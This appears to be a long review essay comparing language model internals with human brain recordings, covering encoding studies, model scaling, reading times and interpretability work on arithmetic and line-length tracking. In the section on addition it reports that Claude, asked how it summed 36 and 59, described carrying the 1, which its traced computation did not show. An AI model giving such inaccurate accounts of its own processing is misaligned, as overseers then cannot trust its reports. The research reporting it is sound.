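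The two teams also disagree about one of the controls. Azizpour and colleagues subtracted the influence of the eight previous words from each embedding, found that the early effect remained, and took this as evidence that correlations between neighbouring words don't explain it. Schönmann and colleagues had shown that a sound recording passes a similar check. In their reply to the reviewers, Azizpour and colleagues acknowledge that leftover regularities might explain the early effect. The studies are not fully independent, since both use the recordings of the same three people and share an author, Jakub Szewczyk.

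### Adding later words to the regression

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King reported in 2023 that the brain seems to look several words ahead. They fitted one encoding model to the embedding of the current word, and another to that embedding combined with those of later words from the story. The measure of prediction was the difference between the two brain scores:

gain = score with current and later words − score with the current word alone

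If the scores were 0.043 and 0.040, for example, the gain would be 0.003. The later words are taken from the story itself, not from a model's guesses, so a gain suggests that the brain activity already contains some information about what is coming. Caucheteux and colleagues found such gains in fMRI data. The gains in frontal areas seemed to come from words further ahead than the gains in areas that handle simpler aspects of language.

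The rival explanation is that adding later words can raise the score even if the brain isn't predicting them. Each fMRI image took about 1.5 seconds, so the researchers had to average the embeddings of several words. Later words in a story usually continue the same topic, so adding them could give the regression a better description of the passage the person is already hearing.

Azizpour and colleagues repeated the comparison with MEG and ECoG, which are fast enough to separate one word from the next. When a word began, embeddings of earlier words improved the predictions of brain activity, but the embedding of the next word didn't. The next word's embedding helped only about 250 milliseconds later. Words were 230 to 240 milliseconds apart on average, so the listener was already hearing the next word by then. Embeddings of words further ahead also helped only after the speaker had said those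 words.

This result is better evidence against pre-activation than the test of whether the early and late codes match. The regression could use any linear code, so adding the next word's embedding could have helped even if the brain represented that word in some abstract form. But the result conflicts with that of Goldstein and colleagues, who found in recordings of the same podcast that adding the upcoming word did improve on using the previous word alone. The two analyses used different embeddings and different sets of electrodes, and nobody has yet shown which difference matters. Speakers also begin to shape their mouths for the next word while finishing the current one, so the sound of the current word can contain information about the next that a listener or a regression could use.

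The new result also doesn't fully explain the fMRI finding. Azizpour and colleagues suggest that fMRI may detect slower processes that combine words into larger meanings, and that people may predict at that level. A listener might expect an arrest in the story without expecting the word "police".

### Smaller responses to expected words

Other evidence comes from how strongly the brain responds, rather than what its activity represents. Neuroscience News' *Human Brains and AI Share Predictive Language Processing Principles* describes a 2026 study in *NeuroImage* by Kölbl and colleagues, who recorded EEG and MEG from 29 people listening to an audiobook. They used three language models to estimate how predictable each noun was. More predictable nouns produced a smaller N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins. Brain activity just before a noun was also greater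 when the noun was more predictable.

The smaller N400 shows that language model probabilities track something that matters to listeners, which agrees with decades of earlier work. But an expected word may also be easier to fit into the sentence once listeners hear it, so the smaller N400 doesn't show that they guessed the word in advance. The extra activity before predictable nouns looks more like prediction, and Goldstein and colleagues found a similar increase before words that GPT-2 guessed correctly. However, predictable nouns tend to follow different words from unpredictable ones, and the activity before them might differ for that reason alone.

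### How an experiment could show prediction directly

An experiment could separate prediction from the effects of earlier words by changing what listeners expect while keeping what they hear as similar as possible. Wang and colleagues came close to this with EEG. Azizpour and colleagues report that Wang's team could tell from brain activity just before a highly predictable noun whether it would refer to something living. But the one-second gap before the noun may have encouraged people to guess in a way they wouldn't in normal conversation.

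A version at normal speed could use pairs of sentences such as "The keys were in her coat and the wallet was in her bag. She reached into her coat and took out the keys." The researchers would vary where the keys are and where she reaches.

| The keys are in | She reaches into | Expected word |
|---|---|---|
| the coat | her coat | keys |
| the coat | her bag | wallet |
| the bag | her coat | wallet |
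| the bag | her bag | keys |

The expected word depends on both sentences together, so it can't be predicted from either one alone. The researchers would also vary which object the first sentence mentions first, and use the same recording of the second sentence up to the final noun, so that neither word order nor pronunciation could reveal the expected word. They would then train a regression to predict from brain activity just before the noun which of the two objects the person expects, and test it on sentences about other people and places. Because the training and test data would both come from before the noun, it wouldn't matter whether the brain encodes the word differently afterwards. Listeners might still think of the keys merely because they heard "coat". Sentences that mention the coat without making "keys" a likely next word would help rule this out.

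Success would show that the brain contains information about the expected word, but not that it uses this information to understand the sentence. To test that, researchers would have to interfere with the activity. They could deliver a brief magnetic pulse to a language area just before the noun and measure how quickly people recognize the noun. If the activity is a useful prediction, the pulse should slow people down more for expected nouns than for unexpected ones. Researchers could also remove the information about the expected word from a language model's activations and see whether the model performs worse on the same sentences. If both interventions impaired performance in the same way, this would be much stronger evidence that the brain and the model share a processing step than any of the correlations.

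## Whether larger and better-trained models match the brain more closely

Most of the evidence comes from GPT-2 or models of similar size. Whether it applies to newer and much larger models depends on how the match changes as models improve. If brain scores keep rising with capability, the most capable models may also be the most human-like internally. If the scores level off or fall, models must be improving in ways that the recordings don't reflect, and we could infer little about GPT-2 XL's successors from its match with the brain.

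### Larger models

Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, compared six models from Meta's OPT family, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on recordings from three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. Using the best layer of each model, they found that the average score across the cortex rose with size up to 30 billion parameters, for a total relative gain of about 15%, which would raise a correlation from 0.100 to 0.115. Their fitted trend line, 4.4% for every tenfold increase in size, would give only about 11%. The amount of brain data had a much larger effect, as fitting the regression on ten times as many stories raised the smallest model's score by 122%.

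The score stopped rising above 30 billion parameters, possibly because of the regression. Each person's training data contained about 33,000 fMRI images. The regression used four delayed copies of each activation, so the 30-billion-parameter model, with 7,168 numbers per word, had 28,672 features. The next larger model had 36,864, more than the number of images, and Antonello and colleagues suspect that this made the weights too hard to estimate. They also found that their best encoding models were close to the noise ceiling in a few areas, where scores could hardly rise any further.

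Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, repeated the comparison with ECoG, using the podcast recordings from Hasson's group. They tested models from four families, with 82 million to 70 billion parameters, on contiguous stretches of the podcast. The models in one family, GPT-Neo, all learned from the same text, so differences between them can't come from the training data, although the largest splits words into tokens differently. The larger GPT-Neo models had significantly higher scores than the 125-million-parameter version at about a third of the 160 electrodes.

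Across the four families, scores levelled off at around 7 billion parameters, although larger models kept improving at predicting the podcast's words. In comments published with an earlier version, *Scale matters*, one reviewer thought the curve could equally show a decline after 13 billion parameters. Hong and colleagues suggest that the largest models have learned rare patterns of language that hardly occur in a 5,000-word podcast. If so, a longer recording might show further gains.

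The best-matching layer also came relatively earlier in larger models. It was about three quarters of the way through the smallest GPT-Neo model (around layer 9 of 12), but for most electrodes it was in the first quarter of the largest (about layer 11 of 44 or earlier). Hong and colleagues conclude that large models need about as many layers as small ones to form general features of the text. The remaining layers may specialize in predicting the next word, or the model may make little use of them. If they do specialize, a larger share of a large model's processing happens after the layer that best matches the brain.

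### Whether longer activations explain the gain

Larger models usually have longer activations, which ranged from 768 to 8,192 numbers per word in the ECoG study. A longer activation makes a chance match in the regression more likely, even if the larger model hasn't learned anything more that is relevant to the brain.

To test this, Hong and colleagues reduced every activation to the 50 combinations of numbers that varied most. Larger models still tended to do better, but all the scores were much lower. A reviewer pointed out that the drop looked bigger for larger models, so the trend may have become weaker. The 50 combinations that vary most also may not be the ones most relevant to the brain. In addition, the paper describes computing the combinations separately for the training and test data. If the team did exactly that, the first combination in the training data could differ from the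 first in the test data, which would make predictions worse for every model.

*Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) controlled for the length of the activation vectors by testing untrained models of the same size. In the first experiment, larger trained models scored higher on three of five datasets, two of which recorded reading times. Lin and colleagues then compared trained and untrained versions of Pythia, a set of models released with saved copies from throughout training. On four of the five datasets, larger untrained versions also scored higher. The advantage of trained over untrained models shrank as the models grew, and on most datasets it disappeared at a few billion parameters.

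Lin and colleagues explain the untrained models' success by comparing them to a reservoir. A network with random weights mixes the current word with earlier ones in thousands of arbitrary ways, and a regression can pick out the mixtures that happen to predict brain responses. This is plausible, but the study probably underestimates what training contributes because it used ordinary linear regression. Hong and colleagues used ridge regression, which works better with long activations. For one experiment in Pereira2018, Lin and colleagues' regression had to fit 5,120 weights for the largest Pythia model from about 308 training sentences. With so little data, the regression may miss information that the trained model contains.

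The evidence supports at most a modest rise in brain scores with model size, and it's unclear how much of the rise comes from what larger models have learned. According to Lin and colleagues, another team found no trend when it chose the same number of units from each model. Neither the fMRI nor the ECoG study found a continuing rise among the largest models it tested.

### What changes during training

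A model's activations stay the same length throughout training, so a score that rises during training can't be due to longer activations.

Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained versions of GPT-2 on 1 million to 1 billion words and tested how well each predicted brain responses to the Pereira2018 sentences. The version trained on 100 million words, roughly what children hear in their first ten years, did nearly as well as any. This would weaken the objection that models resemble the brain only after training on more language than a person could hear in thousands of years. But the study used shuffled splits, so it may show only that a model needs little training to represent which passage a sentence comes from.

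AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, followed models of eight sizes through training on about 300 billion tokens and compared 34 saved versions with five sets of brain recordings. They also measured formal competence, which is knowledge of the rules of a language, and functional competence, which includes reasoning and knowledge of the world. Brain scores followed formal competence more closely than functional competence, which continued to develop throughout training. The link between next-word prediction and brain scores also faded once the models became better at language than people. In the paper's subtitle, they describe this as models "outgrowing" the human language network.

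Models may still become more human-like in other ways. Many neuroscientists think that people reason mainly with brain areas outside the language network, so a model's reasoning could become more or less like a person's without much effect on how well the model matches that network.

*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) provides further evidence on formal competence. As OLMo-2 7B trained, its activations came to predict activity in the left half of the brain, where most of the language network lies, better than in the right. This difference emerged along with the model's performance on grammar tests, but not with its performance on arithmetic or bracket matching. Two Pythia models showed the same pattern. The regressions for both halves use the same activations, so neither the length of the activations nor the rate of words can easily explain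 the left half's advantage.

The study repeated the test with French and Chinese listeners. OLMo-2 learned mostly from English text, so it learned French and Chinese grammar later and more slowly, and the difference between the two halves also developed later and more slowly. A general effect of training is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference. But this doesn't show that the match consists of grammar, because a model probably learns what French words mean at around the same time as it learns French grammar. The evidence from scrambled sentences and property ratings suggests that most of the match reflects word meaning.

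### The language of the training text

*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared seven models with the *Little Prince* brain recordings from 112 English, Chinese and French speakers. LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B have the same architecture and number of parameters, but about 90% of LLaMA-2's training text was English and about 55% of Baichuan2's was Chinese. XLM-R is a smaller model trained on many languages. The table shows their scores in the language areas as shares of the noise ceiling.

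| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B (mostly English) | 85% | 50% | 70% |
| Baichuan2-7B (mostly Chinese) | 59% | 85% | 54% |
| XLM-R (many languages) | 83% | 82% | 81% |

A different institution scanned each language group, so comparisons between groups are risky. But differences between scanners can't explain why LLaMA-2 did better than Baichuan2 on the English data and worse on the Chinese data, because both models were tested on the same recordings. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) also found broadly similar scores across the three languages for six multilingual models, though French scores were lower in some areas.

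So the match depends on how well a model has learned the listener's language, and neither the architecture nor the number of parameters is enough. We would expect this if brain scores reflect shared content, because a model with little training on Chinese will represent less of a Chinese story's content, however it processes the text. Tokenization may also explain part of the difference. Models usually split Chinese words into more tokens than English words, and Guo and colleagues used only the last token's activation for these two models.

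The size of the scores needs checking because two teams got very different results. Guo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.172 for mBERT on the English data. Yang and colleagues, using the same recordings and model, found an average correlation of at most 0.038, even in the best-predicted brain network. The teams chose and averaged voxels differently, which may explain some of the gap but perhaps not all of it.

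### Reading times

A regression on surprisal is much less flexible than one on activations, because surprisal is a single number for each word and depends only on the probability the model gave that word. If a model's predictions resemble people's, its surprisal should be high for the words on which people slow down.

*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that in early studies, better language models fitted reading times better. But Oh and Schuler (2023) found that among larger transformers, models that were better at predicting words fitted reading times worse. Their result has held up in later work, and *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends it to brain recordings. These results aren't all from independent groups, since Schuler also worked on the study with untrained models.

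The main explanation is that larger models predict rare words better than human readers do. Suppose a text gives Burkina Faso's capital as Ouagadougou. A small model might give the name a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is a surprisal of about 10 bits. A large model might give it 90%, or about 0.15 bits. Most readers would still slow down at the name, as the small model's surprisal implies. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models* attributes the poorer fit mainly to words like this, because larger models give rare nouns, verbs and adjectives much lower surprisal. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) describes a second bias, in which larger models increasingly predict too little reading time for names and too much for function words such as "of".

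Readers may also rely on simpler statistics than large models do. An n-gram model predicts a word from only the few words before it. *N-gram-like Language Models* reports that the models whose predictions were most like an n-gram model's fitted reading times best. However, adding a human limitation to a model doesn't necessarily improve the fit. In *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025), transformers whose memory of earlier words fades learned language better than ordinary transformers, but their surprisal fitted reading times worse.

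A large model's human-like predictions may be in its middle layers rather than at its output. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) calculated surprisal from every layer of 30 models, as if each layer were the last. Middle layers fitted reading times better than the final one. But in *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio and Maturo (2026) point out that Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each dataset and tested it on the same data, which favours the middle layers because there are many to choose from.

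Riccio and Maturo measured the layer at which a model's prediction of each word settles. Two words can end up with the same surprisal even if the model's estimate for one settles in the early layers and its estimate for the other keeps changing until late. Across eight sets of English reading data and ten models, people read the late-settling words more slowly. This is closer to a test of shared procedure than an ordinary brain score is, because it compares how the model processes a word with the effort a reader makes. The effect is very small. The measure improved predictions of reading time by about a third as much as a measure of how uncertain the model was before each word. The net gain varied so much between datasets that its average was indistinguishable from zero when Riccio and Maturo allowed for this variation, although in seven of the eight datasets the measure did better than a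 version with the layers shuffled.

The decline in fit for final-layer surprisal is compatible with the modest rise in brain scores. A large model can contain all the information needed to predict brain activity with a regression and also store facts that make its predictions unlike a reader's. Brain scores may therefore be a poor guide to what a model will do, because its behaviour depends on its output and a brain score may depend on a small part of an early layer.

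### Training models away from brain data and towards it

All of these results are correlations across models that differ in many ways. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) instead deliberately changed how closely models match the brain. They started with BERT, GPT-2 small and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and used fMRI data from people who read a *Harry Potter* chapter or a set of podcast stories.

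Merlin and Toneva added a component to each language model that learned to predict a person's brain responses from the model's activations. They reversed the adjustments that training this component would normally make to the language model, so the language model learned to make the brain responses harder to predict. At the same time, they continued its ordinary training on the text to preserve its language modelling. A control model went through the same training with the fMRI images in a scrambled order, so there was no real connection between text and brain responses for the reversed training to remove.

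Merlin and Toneva compared pairs of models only where the brain score had fallen significantly and language modelling performance did not differ significantly. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, the models for six of the eight participants qualified. They then tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language. For each dataset, they used a small classifier to test whether the answer, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, could be extracted from the model's activations.

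Overall, the control models did better in significantly more of these comparisons. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama, just short of significance for GPT-2 on *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055), and inconsistent for GPT-2 on the podcast stories, where the training had removed less of the match. Performance seemed to drop most on grammar and meaning, but the differences for individual areas of language weren't significant when averaged over all the models and datasets.

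Merlin and Toneva's experiment supports the claim that some of the information that predicts brain activity is also useful for language tasks. This is narrower than their conclusion that a match with the brain is necessary to maintain linguistic competence. Brain responses vary with what words mean, so a model made to remove everything related to those responses may lose information about word meaning. It would then do worse on the tests even if it had never processed language the way the brain does. This fits Antonello and Huth's view that brain scores reflect features with many uses.

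The scrambled control rules out general damage from the extra training, but not damage from removing useful information. A better control would use the same method to remove information that comes from a source other than the brain, such as the answers to Singh and colleagues' 35 questions. If that harmed the model just as much, the harm could not be attributed to the connection to the brain. The check on language modelling used only held-out parts of the same stories, so it could have missed a decline on other kinds of text.

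Brain-tuning does the opposite and trains a model to predict brain responses better. Merlin and Toneva's brain-tuned models beat the scrambled controls in every setting, but only the controls had gone through the reversed training, so the comparison changes two things at once. Results against the untuned models were mixed. Tuning BERT on the podcast stories improved it significantly overall, but tuning it on *Harry Potter* brought no significant improvement in any area of language. Merlin and Toneva also cite earlier work in which brain-tuning made speech models better at tasks involving meaning.

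*Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that training on one kind of brain recording improves prediction of another. This suggests that brain-tuning can teach a model something about brain responses to language that isn't specific to fMRI. It doesn't show that the model processes language the way the brain does, since better features alone could improve both predictions.

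### Which models these results cover

Researchers need a model's activations to calculate its brain score, so they mostly study models that anyone can download. The largest model in the fMRI study was OPT with 175 billion parameters, and the largest in the ECoG study was Llama 2 with 70 billion. Lin and colleagues included newer models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families in their first experiment, but used the older Pythia models to compare trained and untrained networks. The studies of training and the experiment that trained models against brain data used models of at most about 7 billion parameters.

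None of these results covers the reasoning models of 2026, which write out many steps before they answer a problem. Applying the same method to one of these models would test how it represents a finished text, such as a story, but would reveal little about how it reasons. To compare reasoning, researchers would need brain recordings from people solving problems and activations from models working on the same problems.

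## Unhuman procedures inside language models and what brain data can say about them

A brain score can't show how a model arrived at its activations. To find out, researchers have to experiment on the model itself. They can alter any activation while the model runs and see how the output changes, which is rarely possible in a living brain. In simple tasks such as adding two numbers, they have found procedures very different from those taught in school. They have also found structures that look surprisingly like ones neuroscientists have described or proposed in brains.

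### Tracing a computation and testing it

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. The model's neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often takes part in several unrelated jobs. The team therefore trained a replacement model that approximates what the neurons do, using 30 million features like those that Lepori and colleagues took from Gemma 2. Some of these features respond to Texas, for example.

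For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, then removed the weak links to leave a kind of flow chart. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the chart leads from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas together with "capital" to the answer, Austin.

The chart describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about how Claude works. The researchers tested it by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for Texas and switched on those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". An encoding model could have shown that the activations contain information about Texas, but the swap shows that Claude uses this information to find the capital.

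Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then they see only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The method also copies from the original model which tokens exchange information, so it can't explain why they do. The published examples are the successes, so they show that certain procedures exist in one model, but not how common such procedures are.

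### Two paths to 95

Most people learn at school to add 36 and 59 from right to left. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 for the tens. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, first examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku does such sums.

To add 36 and 59, Claude works out the sum's approximate size and its last digit separately and in parallel. On one path, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

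Like many people, Claude has memorized the sums of one-digit numbers and makes rough estimates. But its two paths can run at the same time, while the school method has to start with the ones because the tens depend on the carried 1.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the computation for this longer prompt and found the same features as before, not the method Claude had described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating human explanations in its training text, but learned to add through adjustments that made its answers more accurate.

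The same features are also active in texts that contain no written sums. In a list of scientific references, the feature for 6 plus 9 helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, and adding the volume number to the year before that gives 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8. A person writing such a reference would normally just copy the year.

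### Numbers as angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three other models represent the numbers themselves. GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B have 6 to 8 billion parameters each. Each model received all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

In all three models, one part of a number's activation increases steadily with the number's size. Other parts move in circles, like the hand of a clock, and return to the same place every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combination a helix, because a point that circles while moving forward traces a spiral.

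Each unit turns the hand by 36 degrees on the circle that repeats every 10, so all numbers with the same last digit share an angle. To add two numbers, the model can add their angles. A number that ends in 6 is at 216 degrees and one that ends in 9 is at 324. Together they make 540 degrees, which is a full turn of 360 plus 180. Since 180 is 5 × 36, the answer ends in 5. The full turn corresponds to the ten that a pupil would carry, which this circle doesn't record.

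The other circles work the same way. The table shows all four for 36 + 59, with full turns removed.

| Circle repeats every | Degrees per unit | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 0 | 180 | 180 | odd |
| 5 | 72 | 72 | 288 | 0 | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 36 | 216 | 324 | 180 | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 129.6 | 212.4 | 342 | 95 |

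The last circle would be enough if the model were exact, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error gives the wrong answer. On the circle for last digits, neighbouring numbers are ten times as far apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark also suspect that the models use circles for accuracy, since GPT-J's ruler seems too noisy to add precisely.

A model can represent an angle by its cosine and sine, which give the position of the clock hand. One way to combine two angles a and b is the formula

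cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

For 216 and 324 degrees, this gives (−0.809 × 0.809) − (−0.588 × −0.588), or about −1. Within one turn, only 180 degrees has a cosine of −1, so the last digit is again 5.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum and saved the activation for the first number. They then ran it on a sum with a different first number, inserted the saved activation, and measured how much this raised the model's score for the first sum's answer. At the best layer, the full activation raised the score by 8.34. A reconstruction from the helix, which takes nine numbers to describe, raised it by 7.21, about 86% as much. A reconstruction from nine powers of the number (a, a², a³ and so on) raised it by 3.09.

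The researchers also followed the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Components mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the end of the prompt. Components in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that into an answer. The researchers then replaced the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons with values calculated from the helices. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

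However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the central step of their account, in which GPT-J combines the angles, and the cosine formula is their guess. For multiplication, whole-number division and a simple equation, the helix did worse than a general summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama, the most accurate of the three models. They accept that a model may use angle addition together with other methods, and they cite another team that thinks models rely on a collection of rules of thumb instead of a single algorithm.

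The two accounts of addition may be compatible. Claude's path for the last digit could use a circle that repeats every 10, and its estimate could use the ruler. But the teams used different models and tools, so this is speculation.

The code that lets a model add by turning angles may be less alien than it sounds, although nobody would claim to add that way. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits also repeat, every 10 for the ones and every 100 for the tens, so they form a kind of helix too. Grid cells, a type of neuron in mammals' brains, use a repeating code for location and become active at regularly spaced places. Claude's way of combining a rough estimate with a last digit departs more clearly from the method taught in school.

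### Keeping track of a line's length

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026; first released October 2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a closer resemblance to brains in the same Claude model. They studied text with a fixed maximum line length, such as source code or old emails. People writing a card by hand can see when they are running out of room, but Claude receives only a series of tokens. To predict where a line will end, it has to work out how many characters the line already contains, compare that number with the length of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

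In one example, the lines have at most 50 characters, and the last one so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs 10 characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. Only 8 are left, so the model starts a new line.

Ten features represent the number of characters so far in a line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so the mix of active features indicates the position in the line. Gurnee and colleagues compare them with place cells, neurons that each become active when an animal is in a particular place. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges, similar to how animals and people perceive large numbers less precisely than small ones. Other features respond to the distance from the end of the line, as boundary cells in the brain respond to the distance from a wall.

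To find this distance, the model's activations represent the count and the maximum length as positions along two curves. Certain components rotate one curve so that the two line up slightly before the limit. For example, a count of 45 might match a maximum of 50. Several components do this at different distances, and their combined output is more precise than any single component's.

Interventions support this account. When the team removed the count from the activations, the model got much worse at predicting new lines but hardly worse at predicting other tokens. Changing the count for the sentence about aluminum could also change whether the model started a new line.

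The comparison with place cells is an analogy to published findings, and Gurnee and colleagues say that other aspects of the code are unique to language models. The similarity probably doesn't come from learning human language, since mice have place cells too. A simple simulation by the team shows that such curves are a good way to fit many distinguishable positions into a few dimensions. A brain and a model could arrive at similar codes because both have limited capacity.

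The study also shows that a regression can miss how a model stores a quantity. A regression on the activations predicts the character count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, even though the model doesn't store the count along a straight line.

### A workspace for reportable thoughts

Models also resemble brains in how they organize their processing as a whole. According to global workspace theory, the brain handles most information automatically but makes a small part of it available for general use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives posture and breathing as examples of automatic processing. Its example of information people can access is a plan about where to go shopping, which they can describe, control and reason with.

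*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division in language models, found with a new method called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace* (2026) explains that the method measures an activation's average effect, across many contexts, on what the model eventually writes. This picks out the concepts the model is ready to put into words.

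The researchers report that these representations have the properties expected of a workspace. The model can report them, call them up and hold them on request. It uses them for the unwritten intermediate steps of a problem and can pass them to many other computations, while most of its processing goes on without them. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, place them in a band of middle layers. Both neuroscientists helped develop the workspace theory, and Anthropic's team revised its report partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is not fully independent of the study.

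The likeness is in function, and a model could keep a small set of reportable contents apart from the rest by quite different means from the brain's. Still, the theory suggests a possible explanation for Claude's false account of carrying the 1. If its unhuman steps of addition take place outside the workspace, the model can't report them and has to produce a plausible story, as people sometimes do about their own behaviour.

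### What brain scores say about arithmetic

The brain recordings mostly cover reading and listening, and many analyses include only the language network, while arithmetic relies largely on other brain areas. A high score in the language network therefore doesn't rule out an unhuman way of adding. Claude's two paths for addition also don't cast doubt on such a score, because a model could process sentences much as people do and still add differently.

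A successful intervention is stronger evidence about a model's procedures than a brain score, but each intervention covers a narrow task in one model or a few, and researchers tend to publish the cases their tools can handle. Arithmetic may also be especially likely to involve unhuman procedures, because a model that answers immediately has to finish within a fixed number of layers, with much of the work done in parallel, while a pupil can work through the columns one at a time on paper.

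How human brains add is itself only partly known.

To tell from brain recordings which method people use to do a sum, researchers would need to look for steps that belong to only one method, because anyone who gets 95 will represent that number at some point, whatever the method. The school method produces 15 before it produces the tens digit, whereas Claude's method produces a rough total without first working out the last digit.

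Mistakes would also help distinguish the two methods. A person who forgets to carry gets 85 instead of 95, and so does a system whose estimate is too low. But an estimate that is too high could lead to 105, which forgetting to carry can't explain. A bad estimate could also cause an error of ten in 31 + 54, where there is nothing to carry. If people doing sums in their heads often made either of these last two errors, they might be using something closer to Claude's method than to the one they learned at school.

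### Recordings beyond the language network

Two studies from 2026 extended the comparison to other brain systems. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues turned three models into "experts" on six domains: the senses, space, numbers, reasoning, social life and abstract concepts. They either instructed a model to focus on the domain or trained it further on relevant text. They then used a database of published fMRI studies to find the brain areas most associated with each domain, and tested which expert best predicted activity there. The recordings came from 62 people in three datasets. Two datasets used stories and the third used short passages.

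If specialization didn't matter, the expert matching an area would rank in the middle on average. The matching experts ranked better than that in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and the advantage was statistically significant in 12. Control models trained to write pirate English, or instructed to be experts on restoring typewriters, generally showed no comparable pattern. Experts also did better than models given only a list of words from each domain in seven of nine comparisons.

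The effect is very small. Across all 62 people, the matching experts ranked between 0.17 and 0.49 places better than chance, and their predictions had correlations about 0.001 higher than those of the other experts. Specializing a model hardly changed its average score across the whole brain, so a study reporting only that average would have missed the effect.

The study shows that models trained on text contain some information relevant to brain systems for numbers, space and social life, but not that they use this information as those systems do. The participants only read or listened, and none of them had to add numbers. The expert on numbers may simply represent the quantities in a story more distinctly, in which case the match would again reflect shared content.

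Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, used fMRI recordings of 170 people trying to think of original uses for everyday objects. One person suggested writing on a kite. In a control task, they named a typical property of an object, such as "rectangular" for the kite. The researchers gave the same instructions to about 20 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and compared their activations with the brain recordings using representational similarity analysis (RSA).

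In the default mode network, which neuroscientists associate with creative thinking, larger models and models that produced more original ideas tended to match the brain better (correlations across models of 0.55 and 0.52). Neither trend appeared in the control task, or in a brain network that mainly deals with movement and touch. But each trend was clear with only one of the two ways of reducing a prompt's tokens to a single list of numbers. In most comparisons, models also matched the brain about as well in the control task as in the creative task, so much of the match can't be specific to creative thinking.

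Both trends also appeared when the models had only read the instructions. They weakened once the models had written their answers, but stayed positive within one family of models. A match that exists before a model has produced any ideas can't show that the model produces ideas as people do. The match may reflect what the model represents about the object and the task, much as in the studies of reading.

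In the same study, one version of Llama had been trained on the written-out reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. While it was answering, its geometry correlated negatively with the brain responses that accompanied the more creative ideas, whereas the geometry of a version trained for creativity correlated positively with them. These early results come from a few small models, but they suggest that training a model further after it has learned to predict text can move it towards or away from human brain responses.

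### Predicting text and producing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gives a general reason to expect unhuman procedures. In his 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he argues that predicting a text is a different task from producing it, and often harder. One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The person who writes the list can choose 53 and 71 and multiply them to get 3,763. A model given only the product has to factor it to predict what comes next.

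Yudkowsky also uses human error as an example. A tired writer makes a mistake without trying, but a model can predict the mistake only if it represents something about how that writer goes wrong. He concludes that it would be surprising if a system trained to make such predictions ended up thinking as humans do.

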